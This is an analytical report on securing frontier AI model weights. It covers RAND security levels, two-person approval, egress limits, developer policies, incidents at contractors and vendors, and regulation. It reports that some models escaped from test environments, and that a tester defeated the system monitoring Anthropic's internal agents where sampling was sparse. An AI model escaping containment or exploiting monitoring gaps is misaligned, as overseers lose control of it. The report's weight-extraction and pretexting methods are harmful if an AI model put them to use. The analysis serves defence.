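At SL3, RAND suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 could run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 could work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

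Giving fewer people access to the weights leaves an attacker fewer targets, but the protection is limited. If each person has an independent 5 percent chance of being fooled, an attacker who tries 20 people has a 64 percent chance of fooling at least one.

What each person can do therefore matters more. RAND would not let even authorised researchers read the weight files directly, and offers three alternatives. Researchers can use a small set of functions that the security team has approved, such as sending the model text and getting text back. They can run any code on a machine whose output is capped. Or they can work on computers with no outside connection, in a sealed room where nobody may bring in or remove a storage device. Someone who steals a researcher's login could misuse the model through the first two, but could not simply copy the file.

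A function that returns a single weight may look safe to approve, but a program can call it repeatedly until it has all the weights. RAND also points out that an engineer could extract the weights through a function that scores the model by any formula the engineer supplies.

#### Two-person approval

With two-person approval, nobody can reach the weights alone. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic describes a system in which an employee must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over one account must also deceive a second person or take over their account.

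RAND applies the same idea to changes in sensitive code, and stresses that there must be no way to bypass it, such as a "force" option or direct access to the files. At SL4, it also requires changes to the code that guards the weights to wait at least 24 hours before taking effect. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled two engineers' machines could propose and approve a change while both engineers slept.

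#### Illustration: fooling two approvers

Suppose that an attacker fools each approver 5 percent of the time. The chance of fooling both is the chance of fooling the first, multiplied by the chance that the second then agrees as well:

- If the approvers decide independently: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent
- If the second follows the first in 40 percent of cases: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 percent

The second figure is eight times the first and probably more realistic, because a colleague who sees that someone has already agreed tends to assume that person checked. Two people are still better than one, but by a factor of 2.5 rather than 20.

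The result is worse if the requester can choose who approves. An attacker who has fooled one person and can then try 20 colleagues in turn has a 64 percent chance of finding one who agrees, even if each decides independently. The attacker's overall chance of success is about 3.2 percent (0.05 × 0.64). A developer can avoid this by having the system pick the second person at random and alert the security team to every refusal. It can also make the decisions more independent by having the second person call the first on a known number and ask what the request is for.

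Both percentages hold only if the attacker has to fool two people. If one help desk agent can reset both approvers' logins, the attacker needs to fool only that agent, and the chance of success goes back to 5 percent.

#### Encryption in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder with administrator rights on that computer could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a protected area inside the processor that even the machine's administrator can't read.

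RAND sets conditions for keeping weights safe inside a processor's protected area. The processor must create the decryption key inside that area and never release it. The area must run only code that the developer has checked and signed, and that code must output nothing except the model's answers. An attacker would then have to break the hardware or get malicious code signed, and requiring two people to approve code makes the second harder.

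RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technique. But in mid-2024, RAND did not consider it ready for production use on the chips that run AI models, and the versions available for those chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the machine.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit is useful even if every earlier control has failed, because it depends only on the size of the file. Anthropic expects such limits will eventually make it very difficult to take the weights out undetected, even for an attacker who has otherwise compromised its systems. In May 2025, it called its own limits preliminary.

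#### Illustration: how long a copy takes

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so copying them takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it takes 18.5 days.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight takes up only 4 bits, and that part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. So it advises setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size. The table assumes the 2 terabytes use 16 bits per weight. Its last column uses RAND's example of a limit for SL4, which caps yearly output at 5 percent of the full size.

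| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 5% of the full size per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version (0.5 terabytes) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| A tenth of the size (0.2 terabytes) | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 2 years |

A delay of days or months helps only if someone notices the copying before it ends. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 data went undiscovered for 122 days, so 18.5 days would often be too short. To make a full copy take 122 days, the developer would have to limit the total transfer rate to about 1.5 megabits per second, or a tenth of that if the thief needs only a tenth of the data. If copying took years, the limit would work even without detection, because newer models would have overtaken the stolen one by then.

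The limit must also apply to the total traffic across all connections. If each of 10,000 servers could send 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controlled them all could copy a different piece from each and get all 2 terabytes in under three minutes.

Public servers are the hardest case because they have to send data out. Suppose 100,000 people are using a model at once and each receives 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token. The answers alone come to 160 megabits per second, enough to carry 2 terabytes in 28 hours. RAND's 5 percent limit would leave room for only about 16 such users on each protected system. A developer with a popular model can't meet that limit on its public servers, so it has to ensure that nothing except answers gets out. RAND suggests doing this with simple, specialised hardware that can't run an attacker's code.

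Authorised copies need an exception to the limit, for instance when a developer opens a new data centre. An attacker who can't beat the limit will try to get such an exception, so RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. An administrator can also change a limit set in software, so at SL4 RAND would enforce the limit with hardware, such as cables that can't carry more data.

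### Do these limits slow research?

The main objection is that researchers need free access to the weights to do their work. RAND concedes that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals reads the weights directly, and so fits none of its three alternatives. Reviews add delays, and a researcher who has used up an output quota has to wait or ask for more. If a rival without these limits gets ahead as a result, the model the developer protected may soon matter less. Some of RAND's experts thought that output limits would severely harm legitimate work and be ineffective.

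One reply is that the limits need to cover only a small part of the work. RAND's measures for research environments apply to large trained models, not experiments on small ones. Many researchers also need only the results of a run, which are tiny compared with the weights. RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per approved researcher, enough for hundreds of millions of words of uncompressed plain text. Even an attacker who controlled the accounts of 50 such researchers would need more than three years to copy 2 terabytes.

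That quota is less safe than it looks because, by RAND's rule of thumb, the thief might need only a tenth of the data, which would take four months. But it shows that a limit can give researchers ample room and still slow a thief considerably.

There is little evidence on how much these controls slow engineers down. Anthropic wrote that its stricter rules for changing sensitive code had strengthened its defences "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", partly because its model Claude helps review routine changes. But the company was judging its own measures and gave no figures, and its remark covers code review, not egress limits. Anthropic also said that setting egress limits had an unexpected benefit, because it forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

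The cost of staff is easier to measure. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its own share was 5.2 percent.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the protection of know-how and judged that the two lowest levels of protection impose a minimal burden, while the two highest are likely to reshape how an organisation works. They expect protecting weights to conflict less with productivity, because restrictions on a central file interfere less with daily work than restrictions on what people may say to one another. This favours starting with the weights, but it doesn't settle how tight an egress limit should be. No developer appears to have published a comparison of its research speed before and after introducing such a limit. Simple figures would help, such as how long researchers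 wait for approval and how often they run out of quota.

### What remains exposed

All of these controls depend on the developer deciding who can access the machines. When a cloud company hosts the weights, its staff run the buildings, the network and much of the software. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay, argues that a promise to stop corporate spies has to cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon if those companies host the model, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them.

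An outsider taking over an administrator's account by phoning a cloud company's help desk seems more plausible than deliberate theft by the company's management, who would risk the whole business by stealing from a customer. The developer could do everything right and never hear of the call. Anthropic says it requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access. A developer can write such terms into a contract, but it depends on the partner to follow them. Confidential computing would reduce that dependence if it also resisted physical attacks. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can provide the isolation that SL4 requires, although a customised one might.

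The other gap is the developer's own administrators, who have to run the system that issues logins, set the egress limit and maintain the approval software. An attacker who takes over the login system's administrator account could create two accounts and have one approve the other's request. Companies also keep an emergency account, designed to work without the usual checks, for when single sign-on fails. ElAhdan and colleagues recommend locking its credentials away and using it only in an emergency.

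A developer can narrow this gap by requiring two people for any change to the controls themselves, and by putting different teams in charge of the login system, the approval software and the logs. NIST says that authentication can do virtually nothing against deliberate collusion, such as these people choosing to help the attacker. A limit built into the cables would still slow them down, unless one of them could get into the building and replace the cables.

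## What AI developers' security plans say about each route

Most frontier developers publish a plan in which they promise stronger security for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They test each new model for these abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such plans. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these plans in 2023.

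Security takes up little space in these plans. Google DeepMind covers its measures against theft in about a page. Anthropic divides its plan among a main policy, a roadmap of goals, and a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI sets out its own approach to severe risks in the Preparedness Framework, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, relates the company's practices to new laws in California and the European Union.

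### Which attackers the plans cover

#### Anthropic

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is not the same as RAND's SL3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers.

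Until May 2025, ASL-3 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"; Anthropic then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the biological threat that concerns the company involves many people using an unguarded model, and they are more likely to get one through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft. Second, few employees could steal the weights. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once.

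The 2025 policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request more. This makes it unclear whether ASL-3 covers indirect theft. ASL-3 is meant to stop a criminal who takes over such a person's account by phone, but that criminal has the same access as an insider it is not required to stop. Some of Anthropic's controls, such as two-person approval, work against both.

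Anthropic made a larger change in version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped to add protections while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

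#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous ability. For several, it uses a new level, SL2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, and exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes SL2+ as an improvement on the previous version.

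The table compares the two companies' plans. The abilities match only roughly, because each company defines its own thresholds.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Google DeepMind's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with little training or money make weapons of mass harm | ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ |
| Replace a rare expert in designing new biological or chemical weapons | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 | No separate threshold |
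| Greatly help with cyberattacks | No threshold | No threshold | SL2+ |
| Sharply speed up AI development | Research into extreme security, central records of AI work | Roughly SL4 | SL3 |
| Replace the developer's own AI researchers | The same | Roughly SL4 | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |

Google DeepMind accepts that a state might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only SL2+ for such a model, because it expects automated defences to limit the harm and thinks more security would slow innovation too much. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking ability, but its policy has no separate threshold for that ability.

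Two clauses weaken Google DeepMind's security levels. The company uses RAND's levels as goals but does not adopt the specific measures RAND lists for them. It can also accept a lower level if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models, so it could meet its own policy even if every developer's weights were easy to steal.

Google DeepMind also writes that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough against "insider misuse". This claim is about employees who misuse a model, so the measures against insiders who might steal one still apply.

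#### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists security controls for models that reach its High capability level, including layered defences, access limited to what each job needs, multi-factor authentication, and checks on the software supply chain. OpenAI did not tie these controls to a RAND level. It had not yet specified a security standard for the next capability level, Critical, and promised to halt development of any such model until it had. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

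In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to let only a few experts access its most dangerous models and to protect those models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which sets no minimum. Meta has since announced an updated policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the 2025 wording shows only its earlier position. In August 2025, xAI set a goal of stopping motivated non-state attackers, which leaves out RAND's two highest attacker classes.

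### What each plan offers against the three routes

The table covers the plans described above and the developers' own statements about incidents. An outside check counts only if at least its result is public. The rows for Meta and xAI describe the companies' 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Software vendors | Contractors and evaluators | Phone pretexting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named. Recommends central control of outside applications. Cathedral's test found ways in through business software. | Named. Has had rules for outside evaluators since August 2026. No published check of whether they comply. | Not named. Hardware keys and two-person approval would help. No published check. |
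| Google DeepMind | Not named. Tests its own infrastructure, without publishing results. | Lists background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, without mentioning contractors. No published check. | Not named. Its attack exercises could include calls. No published check. |
| OpenAI | Named. Lists supply-chain checks and raised its vendor requirements after the Mixpanel breach. No published check. | General limits on access. No published check. | Not named. Lists multi-factor authentication. No published check. |
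| Meta | No specific control | Limits access to a small group | No specific control |
| xAI | No specific control | No specific control | No specific control |

#### Software vendors

Anthropic comes closest to naming this route. It recommends that developers use "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" to guard against opportunistic theft, and expects to meet that standard itself. Like Salesforce's approved list, these controls would block a caller's malicious program but would not prevent the theft of an approved vendor's tokens.

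In 2024, while preparing for ASL-3, Anthropic published a more detailed, non-binding list of planned security measures, which it keeps online (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to scan every incoming software package, hire outside testers to imitate an attack through the software supply chain, and plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them. Package scanning is aimed at attacks like the one on LiteLLM, and does little to protect messages that a vendor stores on its own servers for a developer.

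Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. The post does not mention the office software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Eight weeks later, Cathedral announced that it had got in through software of that kind.

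Cathedral did not reach the weights, as one would expect if the summer's work had separated them from the office systems. But this was a single test, and Cathedral may not have had the time or permission to go further. OpenAI's data loss through Mixpanel and Google's loss of business contacts from Salesforce are also consistent with such a separation. Attackers have reached these companies' business data through vendors' software, but there is no public evidence that anyone has reached their weights that way. No developer publishes which tokens and keys each vendor holds, so outsiders cannot judge how much harder it would be to reach the weights than the business data.

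#### Contractors and evaluators

The August risk report gives the cause of an incident that Anthropic described only briefly in April. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a password for programs. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. This is very probably the access Bloomberg reported on 21 April, because the month, model, duration and vendor environment all match.

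Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no access to weights or customer data. However, it learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The measures protecting the weights therefore worked, but Anthropic's own checks failed to detect a contractor using the wrong model.

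In the second incident in the same report, Anthropic ran all its human-feedback traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 contract workers, whom only the vendors had vetted, exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

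This was a lapse in filtering, and nobody stole anything. It matters here because a security plan cannot protect a route that its writers overlooked. Anthropic had published a risk report in February, while the filters were off, and later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The Next Web also quotes Anthropic's conclusion that similar problems are now more likely to exist unnoticed.

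Evaluators now get clearer instructions than any other outside party. After models escaped from test environments that summer, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Keep the API keys outside that environment.
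- Have the model try to break out first, under close human supervision.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not touch.
- Watch the run continuously, and stop it if the model leaves its permitted scope.

The first practice would probably have caught the open connection that Irregular left. But the list is designed to keep models from attacking outsiders, and it includes little on preventing model theft. It has no rules on how evaluators log in, who vets their staff, or how soon they must report a stolen key. Anthropic may have put such rules in its contracts. Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents. That review could show whether partners follow the practices.

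The other developers' public documents do not give enough detail to judge how they handle contractors. Google DeepMind lists background and identity checks for "personnel with sensitive access", but does not say whether that includes suppliers' staff. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all used Mercor, and none has published its requirements for such suppliers.

#### Phone pretexting

None of these plans appears to mention phone calls or help desks, but several controls in Anthropic's August report would still hinder an attacker who phones. Staff use hardware keys, and only authorised devices can connect. Cloud administrators must log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon becomes useless. Access to the weights requires a second person.

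Account recovery can bypass a hardware key, and none of the five developers has published how it verifies staff who have lost theirs. Their procedures may be excellent, but outsiders cannot judge them because there are no published tests and no known cases of a call giving an attacker access to a frontier model.

#### Models on partners' machines

The scope clauses also contain little about weights stored in other companies' data centres. Anthropic has written that it requires equivalent controls from partners that run its models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warned in the August report that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers "at uneven security maturity". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless some partners far exceed the required controls or some do not yet meet them. Google DeepMind runs its models largely on Google's own infrastructure, so it depends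 less on outside hosts.

### How far the plans reach on RAND's scale

RAND's security levels provide a common scale for comparing the plans, although no developer has promised to meet RAND's full list of controls. The table compares some of RAND's controls for suppliers, staff and isolation with what developers have published.

| RAND's measure | Level | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|
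| Suppliers that could reach sensitive material are as secure as the developer | SL3 | Anthropic requires equivalent controls from partners that run its models. No plan extends this to all such suppliers. |
| Numerical limits on how many people have each kind of access to the weights | SL3 | Anthropic has reduced standing access, but gives no number. |
| Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying | SL3 | Anthropic planned this in 2024. Google DeepMind lists it as an important measure for dangerous models. |
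| A 24-hour wait before changes to the code that guards the weights | SL4 | No plan mentions it. |
| Limits on outgoing data built into hardware | SL4 | Anthropic limits outgoing data, but does not specify hardware. |
| Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use | SL5 | Anthropic has built prototypes. |

The supplier rule is the most relevant to indirect theft and the furthest from current practice. A developer that followed it strictly would have had to audit Drift, Mixpanel or a labelling company before connecting it to anything sensitive.

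In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and changed targets. But by October it had run some of its work in prototype environments to learn how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Anthropic left physical security largely out of the experiment and has not published the effect on productivity.

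The next, broader target in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic expects that AI might fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it advises the industry to protect a model that capable at roughly SL4. The improvements could therefore arrive several months after the model they are needed for. Anthropic calls its roadmap targets public goals rather than hard commitments.

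The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has been drafting a standard that turns RAND's outline of SL5 into detailed requirements, including some for staff and suppliers. None of the five developers has committed to following it. The draft is useful mainly for planning, because isolated data centres take years to build and a developer that waits for a final standard may start too late.

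### What the law requires

#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

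In the Safety and Security chapter, a developer has to state which attackers its measures should stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for developers, sets the goals of RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final chapter lets each developer set its own goal. The chapter then lists measures, which a developer may replace with others that achieve the same purpose:

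- For logins, multi-factor authentication and strong access management.
- For social engineering, filters that catch suspicious links and attachments in emails.
- For insiders, background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights.
- For the weights, a register of every device and place that stores a copy, encryption, and limits on who and what can use them.

Unlike the developers' own plans, these rules mention social engineering. But the suggested remedy is an email filter, so a developer could follow the example exactly and still not protect its help desk from attacks by phone.

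#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

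The wording is broad enough to include a contractor or a caller with a stolen login, but it does not set a minimum level of security. A developer can be punished for breaking a published promise, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this law, and Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main policy.

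Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that lost its best model to a foreign state might not have to report the theft until someone was harmed. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to report the theft itself.

Neither the Commission nor California appears to have announced a penalty over weight security so far. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, and an investigator would first have to learn of a failure that the developer has strong reasons not to disclose.

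### Can outsiders check any of this?

Critics object that readers have to take most of the developers' security plans on trust. Zvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but "They decide what is a good argument". Frontier Risk similarly complains that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that its answers about the summer's incidents were incomplete, and that nothing in them suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

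Anthropic says it removes details partly to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". This is a sound reason for withholding some details, since a thief who read that an egress limit did not yet cover a new data centre would know where to attack. Developers may also have controls that their documents leave out. Google has protected its staff with hardware keys for years but does not mention them in its framework.

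But the redactions can make a list of controls look stronger than it is. Anthropic names ten controls in its August report and has removed the caveats on six, without identifying which six. If every combination is equally likely, each control has a 60 percent chance of having a hidden caveat, and there is only a 1 in 30 chance that hardware keys, two-person approval and the egress limit all have none. Some of the caveats may be trivial, but a reader can't tell whether they are.

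Some published details help critics more than attackers. For example, Anthropic published the share of its AI agents' traffic that its monitors sample, and ai.rud.is used the figures to point out that the summer's incidents had all happened where the sampling rate was 0.2 percent.

#### What the ratings measure

Several organisations grade the developers. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. In July 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent for risk management, OpenAI 33 percent, Meta 22 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent and xAI 18 percent.

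These grades cover risk management or safety as a whole and are based mostly on published documents and companies' answers to questions. They are reasonable evidence of how openly a developer plans, but poor evidence of how hard its weights are to steal. A developer with a detailed policy could score well despite a careless help desk, and a short policy would lead to a bad score even if the developer's security were strong.

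A tester with inside access can find weaknesses that reading a policy would not reveal. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The test did not cover vendors or social engineering by phone.

#### Confidential audits

An auditor who sees everything and publishes only conclusions could satisfy both sides. Companies already accept this for security certificates such as SOC 2, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, including how it manages suppliers. Customers usually get the full report only under a confidentiality agreement. These audits test whether a company follows its stated controls, which is easier than stopping a well-funded thief.

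Anthropic has designed a similar process for its risk reports. An outside reviewer gets a version with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether the public redactions are reasonable. The policy requires this only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't assess its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, can also ask for a review. The Trust had not done so for the August report (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

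Even a full review of this kind would leave the indirect routes mostly unexamined. Anthropic asks for reviewers with expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, but does not ask for experience in breaking into companies. The reviewer also assesses a report, and so could not tell a help desk that ignores its own rules from one that follows them.

An audit of these routes would have to include attempts to use them. The auditor could phone the help desk posing as a locked-out researcher, try a contractor's login on a model the contractor isn't authorized to use, and check what a vendor's token gives access to. The published summary could be limited to the overall results and whether the developer had fixed the problems by a second visit.

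The auditor would also need to be independent, since a company that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient auditor. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose revenue depends entirely on it and similar firms. It has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI developers, including who should fund them and what they should be allowed to see.
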